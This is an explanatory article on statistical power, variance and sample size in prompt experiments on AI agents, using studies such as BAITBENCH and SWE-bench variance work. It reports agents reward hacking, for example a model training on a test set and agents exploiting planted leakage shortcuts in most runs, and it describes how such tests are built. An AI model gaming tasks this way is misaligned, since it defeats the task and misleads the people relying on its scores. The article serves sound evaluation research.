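# Statistical power and sample size in experiments on how prompts change AI agent behaviour

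## What a prompt experiment on an agent measures, and what power means

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file system and a command line, to work through a task in many steps. Developers steer agents largely with text, such as a system prompt, a task description or a list of rules. A prompt experiment measures how changing that text affects the agent's behaviour. The researcher gives the agent the same tasks with and without the change, counts how often some behaviour occurs, and compares the two rates. Much of this work concerns misconduct, particularly reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

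Statistical power is the probability that such an experiment yields a statistically significant result when the change in the prompt has an effect of a stated size. It depends mainly on how many attempts the researcher observes and how many different tasks they cover. An agent given the same instructions may cheat on one attempt and work honestly on the next, so a comparison of a few attempts can show a large difference when the change has no effect, or no difference when it has a large effect. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, points out that many evaluations nevertheless treat language models as deterministic functions.

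### The parts of the experiment

A run is one complete attempt by an agent, from first prompt to final state (also called a trajectory, rollout or episode). A scenario is one task with its files, its tools and its opportunity to misbehave, and an agent can run it many times. The prompt intervention is the deliberate change in text. An arm is one of the prompt conditions being compared, such as "with the rule" or "without the rule". When a run ends, a person or another language model scores whether the agent cheated, yes or no. The base rate is the share of yes scores in the arm without the intervention, and the prompt effect is the difference between the two arms' shares, in percentage points.

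*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) began with a pilot that had all of these parts at almost the smallest possible size. The pilot used PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which an agent trains a small language model to do well on a given test within a time limit. Here, Claude Opus 4.6 had five hours to train a model for a test of grade-school maths problems. The researchers removed four rules against particular cheats from the prompt in both arms, and in one arm they also added a one-line instruction to log every experiment to a file, with its result and a short description. Each arm had three runs. The agent cheated in two of the runs without the logging instruction and in none of the runs with it. In one of those two runs it trained on the test set, and in the other it inspected the test set and altered its training data accordingly.

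The fall from 67% to 0% is weak evidence that the logging line reduces cheating. Fisher's exact test, the standard test for small tables of counts, gives it a p-value of 0.4. If the line makes no difference, the two cheating runs are equally likely to be any of the 15 possible pairs among the six runs. Three of those pairs lie wholly in the arm without the line and three wholly in the arm with it, so chance alone produces a split this uneven in 6 cases out of 15. Even the most extreme outcome, three cheating runs in one arm and none in the other, would have given p = 0.1, so this test cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05 with three runs per arm.

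In another comparison from the same pilot, agents cheated in four of five runs without the four rules and in none of four runs with them (p = 0.048). But the time budget and the small model to be trained also varied from run to run, and not in the same way in both arms. Unless the arms differ only in the prompt, a low p-value can't show that the prompt caused the difference. Prasad and colleagues acknowledged that they had not repeated any of these experiments across many agents or runs, but they still drew the lesson that strict instructions to follow a scientific process, combined with tighter scaffolding, make cheating less likely.

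### The main BAITBENCH study

For their main study, the same researchers built scenarios that were practical to run by the hundred. Each is a table of synthetic data with 50 numeric features per row and a target to predict. The agent edits a Python file to get the best score it can on a public test set, and it can score its predictions there any number of times. The researchers planted a shortcut in the public test set but not in a second test set that the agent never sees, so a score that comes from the shortcut drops sharply on the second set.

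There are three task families. In the entity-overlap family the target follows

y = βᵀx + bₑ + noise,

where x is the row's features, β a set of weights that an honest model can learn, and bₑ an offset belonging to the row's entity (a user or a device, say). The same entities occur in the training data and the public test set, so an agent can look the offset up instead of predicting anything. In the near-duplicate family every public test row has near copies in the training data with exactly the same target, and copying it gives a nearly perfect score. In the no-signal family the labels are coin flips. Honest accuracy is 50%, and anything reliably above that comes from fitting the public labels.

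Prasad and colleagues crossed the three families with three data sizes (100, 10,000 and 100,000 rows) and generated ten fresh datasets for each combination, which made 90 scenarios. They planned 1,260 runs, with seven agents each attempting every scenario once under each of two prompts. Language-model judges scored 1,258 of the runs. The baseline prompt contained no general instruction about validity, but it forbade using the test labels except through the scoring program. The second prompt added a rule that a better score does not count as success if it appears to depend on leakage, duplication, entity overlap or another shortcut specific to the benchmark. Cheating fell from 60.2% to 54.0% of runs, an estimated reduction of 6.21 points (95% confidence interval 2.95 to 9.54, p = 0.001).

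The researchers also tested the idea behind the logging line again. Both prompts now included logging, so they added a reflection step in which the agent had to mark every logged experiment as valid, invalid or unsure and give a one-line reason. Four agents produced 71 such runs, which the researchers matched with earlier runs under the validity rule. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, agents cheated in 35 of 63 without the reflection (55.6%) and 40 of 71 with it (56.3%). Including the eight matched runs that had no log, the counts are 35 of 71 and 40 of 71. The paper presents this as a failure to reproduce the pilot effect, but the experiment tested a related instruction, on other tasks and with more agents. The direct evidence on the logging line is still three runs per arm.

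### Standard errors, intervals and significance

If an agent cheats with true probability p, the share of cheating among n independent runs varies from one experiment to the next with a standard deviation of

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

This is the standard error of the rate. For the baseline arm of the main study, with p near 0.6 and n = 628, it is 2 percentage points. The standard error of a difference between two independent arms is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which here is a little under 3 points. The published interval implies a smaller standard error, about 1.7 points, because the researchers compared runs on the same datasets.

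A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. For large samples it is roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Arawjo explains in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that charts of AI results often show one standard error either way, which captures the true value only about 68% of the time. He adds that the standard error is a poor guide to the interval when there are fewer than about 30 observations. In the pilot, for example, the formula gives a standard error of zero for 0 cheating runs in 3, as though the true rate were known exactly, while an exact binomial method gives an interval from 0% to 71%. For 2 in 3 the exact interval runs from 9% to 99%, so the two intervals overlap between 9% and 71%.

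A result is statistically significant when its p-value falls below a threshold the researcher fixed beforehand, conventionally 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the intervention has no effect. A significant result for an intervention that has no effect is a false positive. The threshold sets how often false positives occur, so a team that tests twenty useless prompt lines at 0.05 each should expect about one to look effective.

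Few papers in the field do this arithmetic. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 reviewers read 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so the share that used a test is at most 16.0%. Reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately (a mean kappa of 0.52 across all the questions), and the sample ends before most of the recent studies of agents. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that repeats the figure, adds the fair caution that it does not show that all the reported differences are noise, only that many strong claims lack the analysis they need.

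### Power and the minimum detectable effect

A false negative is a non-significant result for an intervention that has an effect. Power is one minus the probability of a false negative, and it always refers to an effect of a particular size. An experiment may have high power to detect a fall of 40 points and almost none to detect a fall of 5.

The calculation takes two steps. A two-sided test at the 0.05 level gives a significant result when the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true effect, so if the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all experiments would fall short. For 80% of them to clear the line, the true effect has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors out. Hence

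minimum detectable effect ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE.

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that the design would detect with the stated power, usually 80%. For the validity rule it was about 2.8 × 1.7, or 4.7 points. For the reflection test, treating the 134 runs as independent gives a standard error of 8.6 points for the difference and a minimum detectable effect of 24 points. The 95% interval for reflection runs from a reduction of 16 points to an increase of 18. An effect as large as the validity rule's, in either direction, is well within that interval. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they call the conclusion descriptive and disclaim any precise equivalence.

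Suppose reflection lowered cheating by 6 points. The main study's design would detect an effect of that size about 95% of the time, but the smaller reflection test would detect it only about 11% of the time. To be significant, the smaller test's estimate would have to exceed 16.8 points, nearly three times the true effect. Low power therefore hides real effects and exaggerates the ones that reach significance, which are also the most likely to be published. The pilot had zero power to detect any possible effect, including the complete elimination of cheating.

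Some recent studies report their minimum detectable difference. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tests whether computer-use agents disclose private information, gives 11.7 points for its main study (n = 117) and 17.2 points for a smaller one (n = 50). Its subgroups contain between 18 and 75 cases, and it treats comparisons among them as descriptive, not as tests. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), on how the stored memories of language models drift when one model replaces another, applies the factor of 2.8 after the fact. With 172 observations, it could detect a difference of about 0.033 on the drift score, but the observed difference was 0.009. Detecting an effect that small would take some 10 to 15 times as many observations, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

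Asking for more than 80% power also costs more runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) works out the price for comparing two agents on a benchmark score that varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 points from one pass to the next. Detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 passes per agent at 80% power and 15 at 95%. (A "run" in that paper is a pass over the whole benchmark, and so contains many runs in the sense used here.)

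All of these calculations need an estimate of the variance, and the purpose of a pilot is to provide one. Three runs per arm are too few even for that. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a recommendation by Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) to use at least 20 pilot runs.

### What a claim can cover

"The validity rule reduces cheating" may refer to the 90 datasets that the agents worked on or to tasks with planted shortcuts in general, to one wording of the rule or to any warning against leakage, and to the seven agents tested or to agents in general. These claims need different evidence, and a given standard error is correct for only some of them. The experiment has to include several instances of whatever the claim generalises over, chosen so that they represent the rest.

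| | Narrow claim | Broad claim | Needed for the broad claim | In the main study by Prasad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | These scenarios | Scenarios of this kind | Many scenarios from a described source | 90 datasets from three generators |
| Wording | This wording | The idea behind it | Several wordings of the same idea | One validity rule |
| Model | This model version | Models in general | Several models and versions | Seven agents |

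The published interval of 2.95 to 9.54 points comes from resampling the datasets within each family and size, so it reflects uncertainty about other datasets from the same generators. It does not include uncertainty about a fourth family, a second phrasing of the rule or an eighth agent, and the effect differed a good deal among the seven agents tested.

The argument is an old one in psychology. In 1973 Herbert Clark gave the name "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" to the mistake of testing many people on a few words and then drawing conclusions about language. He used a thought experiment that Coleman had devised in 1964, and which *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells for an AI audience. Two experimenters want to know whether people respond differently to nouns and to verbs. Each picks nouns and verbs at random and tests participants on those same words. One finds significantly higher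 scores for nouns, the other for verbs. Both sets of statistics are correct for the words used. More participants would only strengthen the contradiction, because it comes from the words, which each experimenter sampled only once.

The same thing happens in experiments on agents, where runs correspond to participants and scenarios correspond to words. A thousand runs on five scenarios measure the effect in those five scenarios very precisely but give little information about the effect in other scenarios.

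The harm this mistake does depends on how much the effect varies between items. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments on words and found that the false positive rate could be at least ten times the nominal rate in extreme cases. They also found that Clark's preferred corrected test was very conservative when the items differed little, and missed real effects. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that researchers using brain scans routinely compare five pictures or words with five others, though hardly anyone would do so with highly variable people.

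Tal Yarkoni extended Clark's argument to most of psychology in *The generalizability crisis* (2020). He calls a factor fixed if changing it would change the research question, and random if a replication could use other instances of it and still address the same question. By this definition, the scenarios in a prompt experiment are nearly always random. Whether the wording is fixed or random depends on the claim. It is fixed for a company that wants to know whether to ship one particular sentence, and random for a researcher who writes that "asking agents to reflect" does not help.

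Yarkoni's main example is a replication of "verbal overshadowing", the finding that people who describe a criminal's face in words recognise it less well afterwards. The replication had over 2,000 participants at 31 sites, all of whom watched the same video. Yarkoni refitted the data with an assumed amount of variation between videos. A variance of 0.05, smaller than the 0.075 he estimated between sites, was enough to extend the 95% interval below zero. He had to assume the variance because data from a single video contain no information on how videos differ, and no later analysis can supply it. The same limit applies to what a prompt study with a single wording can show about differences between wordings.

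The journal printed 38 commentaries along with Yarkoni (2022), according to *Replies to commentaries on the generalizability crisis*. The most relevant objection here comes from *There is no generalizability crisis* (Lakens, Tunç and Tunç, 2022), which argues that researchers cannot be expected to sample from the universe of possible ways to test a psychological concept, because no one can define it. This is partly right for agent experiments. The program that generates BAITBENCH's datasets defines their universe exactly, and the researchers sampled from it, but "realistic software tasks" and "the idea behind this sentence" have no such definition. It is sensible to claim only as much as the source of the sample allows, such as results for tasks from this generator, issues from these repositories, or paraphrases written by these people to this brief. A broader claim may well be right, but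 it has to be supported by argument and further experiments, because the confidence interval does not cover it.

Researchers have some reason to be stricter when testing language models than psychologists have been. *Can We Count on LLMs?* reports that intuitions about which details of a task matter can be badly wrong, because a change that doesn't affect human performance may still alter a model's. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) applies the fallacy to single outputs, where a researcher who generates one response per prompt mistakes random variation from sampling for an effect of the prompt. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) uses Clark's argument to re-evaluate GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of maths problems, and points to mixed-effects models, which estimate the variation between items alongside the effect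 of interest.

NIST, the US standards agency, made this distinction official in AI 800-3, its February 2026 report on statistical models for AI evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, the report separates benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance across a broader population of similar questions). Few benchmarks draw their questions randomly from such a population. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling for at least some of their items, while 12.3% relied entirely on whatever data was readily available and another 27.0% relied on it partly.

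### Writing the claim down before the first run

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers collected striking anecdotes but rarely asked what an animal with no grasp of language would have done. The programme collapsed when Herbert Terrace recorded sessions with his chimpanzee Nim, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been cueing them without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote and lack of control conditions in studies of scheming. They say they want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

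The cheapest protection is a written claim that dates from before the data. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, asks researchers to fix in advance the type of claim, the unit of analysis, the rule for stopping, and the intended scope across models, versions and dates. For a prompt experiment the core of it fits in a sentence:

> Adding the line "Do not edit the test files" to the system prompt of agent A, version V, lowers the share of runs with a test-file edit by at least 10 percentage points, averaged over scenarios drawn at random from list L.

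The behaviour is specific enough for two people to score a run alike. The arms differ by one line. The population is list L and one model version, so anyone who later extends the result to coding agents in general will notice that they are doing so. The description should also include a stopping rule, because a researcher who checks after every few runs and stops as soon as p drops below 0.05 will have a false positive rate well above 5%.

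The last part, the 10 points, is the smallest effect that would matter. It has to come from the decision the experiment will inform, because statistics cannot provide it. A line that has no drawbacks may be worth adding for a reduction of 3 points. A line meant to replace human review of the agent's work has to bring the rate close to zero, so the remaining rate matters more than the difference. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes it a design rule to separate statistical from engineering importance before running anything. For example, the validity rule's effect is significant at p = 0.001, but agents still cheated in more than half of the runs. If the researchers had declared beforehand that only a reduction of 10 points would matter, their interval, which ends at 9.54, would have ruled that out.

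A researcher who chooses the smallest effect that matters after seeing the results can fit it to them. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how far language-model judges react to the phrasing of their instructions, treats changes below 0.02 in its score as practically meaningless, and states that it set this figure after the results for the first judge were in. It also checked whether each of its comparisons could have detected an effect as large as the one it reported. For the preference task 13 of 20 could not, and for the relevance task 13 of 24 could not. A small estimate from such a comparison is not evidence that the effect is small, so *JudgeSense* bases its main claims on pooled data. A researcher who chooses the smallest effect that matters in advance can make the same check before paying for any runs. If the design's minimum detectable effect is 24 points and the effect that matters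 is 10, the experiment needs a standard error less than half as large, which requires nearly six times as many observations if they are independent.

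## Where the variation in agent behaviour comes from

Runs of an agent are rarely independent, because they share scenarios, a model version, prompt wording, and often the day the provider served the model. Each of these can change how often the agent misbehaves, and some also change how much a prompt intervention helps.

| Source | Effect on a comparison of two prompts | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
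| Sampling and serving | Runs of the same scenario end differently within each arm | More runs |
| Scenario, base rate | The agent misbehaves often in some scenarios and rarely in others | Running both arms on the same scenarios |
| Scenario, prompt effect | The intervention works better in some scenarios than in others | More scenarios |
| Wording | One phrasing of an idea works better than another | More wordings |
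| Model version | The base rate and the prompt effect both change | More versions |
| Scaffold (the program that gives the model its tools and runs its loop) | The base rate and the prompt effect both change | More scaffolds |
| Provider over time | The base rate shifts between arms that run at different times | Interleaving the arms |
| Scorer | Random errors blur the difference, and errors that favour one arm distort it | More runs for random errors, a better scorer for the rest |

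### The outcome as a sum

Let y be 1 if the agent misbehaved in a run and 0 if it did not. Let a be 1 in the arm with the prompt intervention and 0 in the other. Then

y = m + b + t + a(δ + S + W + V + H) + e.

Here m is the average base rate, b is this scenario's difference from that average, and t is any shift in the provider's service at the time of the run. The average prompt effect is δ, and S is the difference from δ in this scenario. W, V and H are the corresponding differences for the wording, the model version and the scaffold. The last term, e, is any remaining variation between runs that share all of these, including random scoring errors.

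If both arms run on the same scenarios at the same times, b and t cancel when the researcher subtracts one arm's rate from the other's. With R runs per scenario in each arm, the variance of the estimated effect is then roughly

Var(S)/n_S + Var(W)/n_W + Var(V)/n_V + Var(H)/n_H + (σ₀² + σ₁²)/(n_S × R),

where n_S is the number of scenarios, n_W the number of wordings and so on, and σ₀² and σ₁² are the run-to-run variances in the two arms. The formula leaves out combinations, such as a wording that works only in certain scenarios.

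R appears only in the last term, so more runs shrink that term towards zero and leave the other four unchanged. Suppose the effect varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 5 points. However many runs it uses, a study with one wording then has a standard error of at least 5 points for any claim about the underlying idea, and a minimum detectable effect of at least 14 points.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) builds a fuller version of this model from generalizability theory, the branch of psychometrics that deals with several sources of error at once. Messing reanalyses 22,198 runs of 17 models in six scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The leaderboard's intervals reflect only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring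 models. Once Messing accounts for differences in how models respond to scaffolds (a standard deviation of 3.5 points), the intervals separate none of the pairs. These figures are for benchmark scores. A scaffold that changes scores may not change the effect of a prompt, but testing whether it does requires more than one scaffold.

### Sixty thousand runs on 500 tasks

The best measurement of run-to-run variance in coding agents comes from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus. They tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub with unit tests for checking the agent's fix. The models were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding) and the larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in two scaffolds, the minimal nano-agent and the richer R2E-Gym, with two temperature settings in each. They ran each of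 these twelve configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs.

Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. For example, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature averaged 23.9%, but single passes ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. The standard deviation between passes was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The standard deviation is the figure to use in a power calculation, because the range grows with the number of passes. If it is 1.5 points, the difference between two single passes of the same agent has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points based on one pass per condition may be only noise.

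The standard deviation is only 1.5 points because each pass averages over 500 tasks. A stress test with 20 scenarios, one run per scenario and the same variance within each scenario would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points per arm and 10.6 points for the difference between arms.

Temperature controls how freely a model samples its next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, which should make every repeat identical, but the passes still had standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points, compared with 0.7 to 1.5 at the recommended settings. (The paper's abstract gives "exceeding 1.5" for temperature 0, which is true of three of the six configurations.) Ten passes are too few to establish that temperature 0 makes scores less stable, but the scores clearly still vary. They can vary because the hardware adds up long lists of numbers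 in an order that depends on the machine and on the other requests in the same batch. A different order changes the rounding slightly, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

Setting the temperature to 0 can also change how many tasks an agent solves. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2 barely changed (63.5% and 63.8%). Researchers who use temperature 0 still need to repeat runs, and they may be testing the agent in a configuration that nobody deploys.

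The scaffold made the largest difference. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, whereas DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% and 34.4%. An experiment that used only R2E-Gym would have shown almost no difference between the two models. The cause isn't clear because the scaffolds differ in several ways, including the limit on tool calls per run, which is 500 in one and 100 in the other.

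### How an early difference grows

Bjarnason and colleagues also found that two runs of the same task began to differ within the first 1% of the run. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token, counted from the end of the shared prompt, was token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0.

A model generates each token from all the text before it, so a single different token changes the probabilities of every token that follows. At first this may affect only phrasing, but it matters more once it changes a tool call, because a different command returns different output, which stays in the context and affects every later decision. For example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0, given the task of changing a class in the Django web framework, produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one run turned to searching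 for the class and the other to checking the source code more generally. The first run searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the syntax. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

Most early differences matter less than this. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office-type tasks, using simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order (an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1) but often with different arguments (0.69). Where the sequence of tools was consistent across runs, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where it was not. Consistency of arguments had no significant relation to correctness. The first two steps accounted for 60% of first divergences, which is less striking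 given that even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average.

Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to increase the variance further, although they did not vary task length to test this. If the outcome is yes or no, such as whether an agent misbehaves, the variance between runs of a given scenario is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of misbehaviour in that scenario. This variance is at most 0.25 however long the run, though longer runs can bring more scenarios close to that maximum.

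In a prompt experiment, single transcripts provide almost no evidence of what caused a difference in behaviour. The two arms start from different text, so their runs diverge from the first few tokens even if the added line does not affect the behaviour.

### The share of variance between scenarios

The published scores of a benchmark contain enough information to separate the variance within tasks from the variance between them. Suppose an agent solves task i with probability pᵢ. If runs are independent, the score of one pass over N tasks has variance

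(average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / N.

DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym scored 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks. The average variance within a task is therefore 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11. The total variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 34.4% is 0.344 × 0.656, or about 0.23. So roughly half of the variance comes from differences between runs of the same task, and the rest comes from differences in difficulty between tasks.

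The intraclass correlation is the share that lies between tasks:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²),

where σ_b² is the variance between scenarios and σ_w² the variance between runs of the same scenario. It is also the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. At 1, every run of a scenario ends the same way and a repeat adds no information. At 0, runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones. The design effect, which measures how much repeated runs on the same scenarios inflate the variance, follows directly from it.

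The ICC in the example is 0.5, but this estimate is rough because the standard deviation comes from only ten passes. The 95% interval for that standard deviation of 1.5 points is 1.0 to 2.7, which is consistent with any ICC from 0 to about 0.76. Across all twelve configurations, the same calculation gives a within-task share of the variance between 18% and 93%, with both extremes from Qwen3-32B. The average is 49%, so "about half" is a fair summary of the study, although no single configuration establishes it.

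In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) proposed the ICC as a standard measure for agents. They ran most of their agents 64 times per question on the GAIA benchmark, which tests reasoning and tool use at three levels of difficulty, and on FRAMES, which tests the retrieval of facts from several documents. On the full GAIA set, the ICC ranged from 0.30 (GPT-4o with web search, hardest level) to 0.77 (GPT-5 with web search, easiest level). On a sample of 50 FRAMES questions, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.74.

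An agent's ICC can rise even when its runs become less consistent. Mustahsan and colleagues read a high ICC as a sign of a consistent agent, and advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too. On the hardest level of GAIA, the ICC rose from 0.30 for GPT-4o to 0.63 for GPT-5, which they describe as a dramatic improvement in consistency. But the variance between runs of the same question, calculated from their published figures, also roughly doubled, from about 0.04 to 0.09. GPT-4o answered only 6.6% of these questions correctly, so most of its runs failed and the results varied little. The ICC rose because GPT-5 could answer some of the questions and not others. A power calculation needs both the variance between questions and the variance between runs, because the ICC gives only their relative size.

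In *EVA-Bench*, by contrast, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) found more variance between runs of the same scenario than between scenarios. Their benchmark tests voice agents that handle calls to an airline, a healthcare personnel department and an IT help desk, with another AI system playing the caller. They ran four agents through all 213 scenarios five times, and for metrics that needed judgement, a language model graded each run three times. Variance between runs was the larger of the two for every agent on all nine metrics, except for one agent's faithfulness to its instructions, where runs accounted for 40.4% of the variance and scenarios for 41.9%. Differences between repeated grades of the same run accounted for 5.5% to 37.5% of the variance on the metrics the language model graded.

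| Study | Outcome | Share of variance between scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Software issue solved, twelve configurations | About 0.5 on average |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | GAIA easiest level, GPT-5 | 0.77 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | GAIA hardest level, GPT-4o | 0.30 |
| Bogavelli and colleagues | Caller's task completed, four agents | 0.33 to 0.47 |
| Bogavelli and colleagues | Agent spoke at the right time, four agents | 0.07 to 0.22 |

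Each of these shares is specific to one combination of agent, task set and metric. A benchmark that mixes trivial and near-impossible questions almost inevitably has a high ICC. The scenario explains little of the variation in whether a voice agent interrupts the caller, because interruptions have little to do with which flight the caller wants to change. The analysis of EVA-Bench also removes the average differences between its three domains before computing the scenario share, and the simulated caller adds variation between runs. Which scenarios are hardest also differs between agents. Bogavelli and colleagues attribute between 4% and 18% of the variance to scenarios that are unusually hard for one agent.

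None of these outcomes is misconduct, and there is no reason to expect cheating to follow the same pattern. An agent that always takes the shortcut in a third of the scenarios and never in the rest has the same base rate as one that takes it in a third of its runs in every scenario, but the first has an ICC of 1 and the second an ICC of 0. Prasad and colleagues can't distinguish these cases for any one agent in their main study, because each agent attempted each dataset only once under each prompt. Doing so requires running the same agent repeatedly on some of the scenarios before the main experiment.

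### Drift at the provider

Most researchers use commercial models through a provider's servers, and the service behind a model's name can change without notice. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that the same open-weight model differs between providers and over time in speed, availability and how much text it accepts. These differences can alter an agent's behaviour even if the model's weights stay the same, for example by cutting off a long run. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) offers a possible explanation for changes in quality, which is that demand peaks during working hours and some of the measures that keep response times down under load also degrade the output.

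There is little evidence that the answers themselves drift from day to day. The most worrying figure comes from an undated blog post by Scale, a company that sells AI evaluation. It reports that identical tests scored by language-model judges gave results up to 10–15% apart on different days. The post doesn't include the underlying data, and ordinary noise in the judges may explain much of the variation. Scale then averaged the scores of three judges with slightly different prompts, which cut the variance by at least half. Averaging three independent judges would cut the variance from random noise by two thirds, but it would do little about a shift in the service that affected all three at once.

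*Agents of Discovery* (2025) found little drift when it ran an agent based on GPT-4.1 on a data-analysis task over five days that included a weekend. Responses came faster at the weekend, but the average results were fairly stable. However, those averages cover only successful runs, so they would not show a problem that caused runs to fail. Five runs failed on Monday and four on Wednesday, which the researchers regarded as normal fluctuation, a plausible explanation with so few runs.

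Drift is worth guarding against because it can limit the effects an experiment can detect. Suppose a team runs the arm without the rule on Monday and the arm with the rule on Tuesday, and the underlying rate of misbehaviour varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. This adds a standard error of 2.8 points to the comparison, because each arm is affected by a different day's variation. More runs on those two days don't reduce it, so the minimum detectable effect can't fall below about 8 points. The team also can't estimate the shift from its data, because the prompt and the day changed together.

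Interleaving the arms keeps slow changes at the provider from biasing the comparison and takes almost no extra work. The researcher divides the experiment into blocks, each with one run per arm on the same scenario, and launches the runs in a block together or one after another in random order. Any slow change then affects both arms about equally and cancels in the difference. The researcher should also request a dated model version where the provider offers one, use a single provider for an open-weight model, and log the time of each run and the model version the server returns. If the provider replaces the model during the experiment, the completed blocks are still valid comparisons, and the researcher can use the log to analyse the runs before and after the change separately.

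Interleaving doesn't help if the change alters the prompt effect itself. The experiment then estimates an average effect over the period in which it ran.

### Estimating the components in a pilot

A pilot can only measure a source of variation that it samples more than once. With one run per scenario, it cannot separate differences between scenarios from differences between runs. A workable pilot for a single wording and model version has four steps.

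1. Draw scenarios at random from the list that the main experiment will use.
2. Run each scenario several times in both arms, with the arms interleaved and spread over several days.
3. Score some of the transcripts twice, to see how often the scorer disagrees with itself.
4. Compute the share of runs with the behaviour for each scenario and arm, and from these shares the variances below.

With R runs per scenario in each arm, and p̂ for the observed share in one scenario and arm:

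- Run-to-run variance in an arm: the average of p̂(1 − p̂) over the scenarios, times R/(R − 1).
- Variance between scenarios in an arm: the variance of p̂ across scenarios, minus the run-to-run variance divided by R.
- Effect variance across scenarios: the variance of the difference in p̂ between the arms, minus the sum of the two arms' run-to-run variances divided by R.

The subtractions matter because shares based on a few runs vary by chance even when the scenarios are identical. Mustahsan and colleagues did not subtract, and their ICC for GPT-4o on the hardest level of GAIA fell from 0.43 with two trials per question to 0.38 with four and 0.30 with 64. With the subtraction, the four-trial estimate is 0.27 and the 64-trial estimate is still 0.30. The subtraction sometimes gives a negative variance estimate, which researchers usually replace with zero. A negative estimate means that the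 pilot was too small to detect the component, which may still exist.

To support a claim about several wordings, model versions or scaffolds, the pilot needs to include several of each, preferably in all combinations. A mixed-effects model can then estimate all the variance components together, as Messing recommends. He warns that the result depends on which prompts and judges the pilot includes, and treats the result as a diagnostic rather than a mechanical rule.

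Small pilots measure some of these components much better than others. One example is a pilot with 20 scenarios and five runs per scenario in each arm (200 runs in all), where the run-to-run variance is 0.11 in both arms, the ICC is 0.5, and the true prompt effect varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 10 points. This pilot will usually estimate the run-to-run variance to within about 40% of its true value, but the 95% interval for the ICC in one arm will run from about 0.3 to 0.7. Estimating the ICC with a standard error of at most 0.03, as Mustahsan and colleagues recommend, would take about 250 scenarios with five runs each.

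The pilot estimates the effect variance least precisely, although this variance determines how far a result extends to new scenarios. Random variation between runs contributes 0.044 to the variance of the observed differences, and true variation in the effect contributes only 0.010. A typical 95% interval for the standard deviation of the effect would run from 0 to about 21 points. The pilot therefore can't distinguish a rule that works equally well in every scenario from one that works in some and backfires in others. Variation between wordings is even harder to estimate. With three wordings, the interval for the standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to six times the estimate, even if the researcher measures the effect of each wording perfectly.

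A pilot of this size is better at showing which component is largest than at measuring how large it is. In a check by Messing, a small sample led to the same broad advice about where to spend the budget as a full run eight times as large. It's safer to size the main experiment using a value near the top of the interval than the pilot's best estimate. In the example, that means planning for an effect that varies by 20 points between scenarios instead of 10, which quadruples the number of scenarios needed to keep that part of the error the same.

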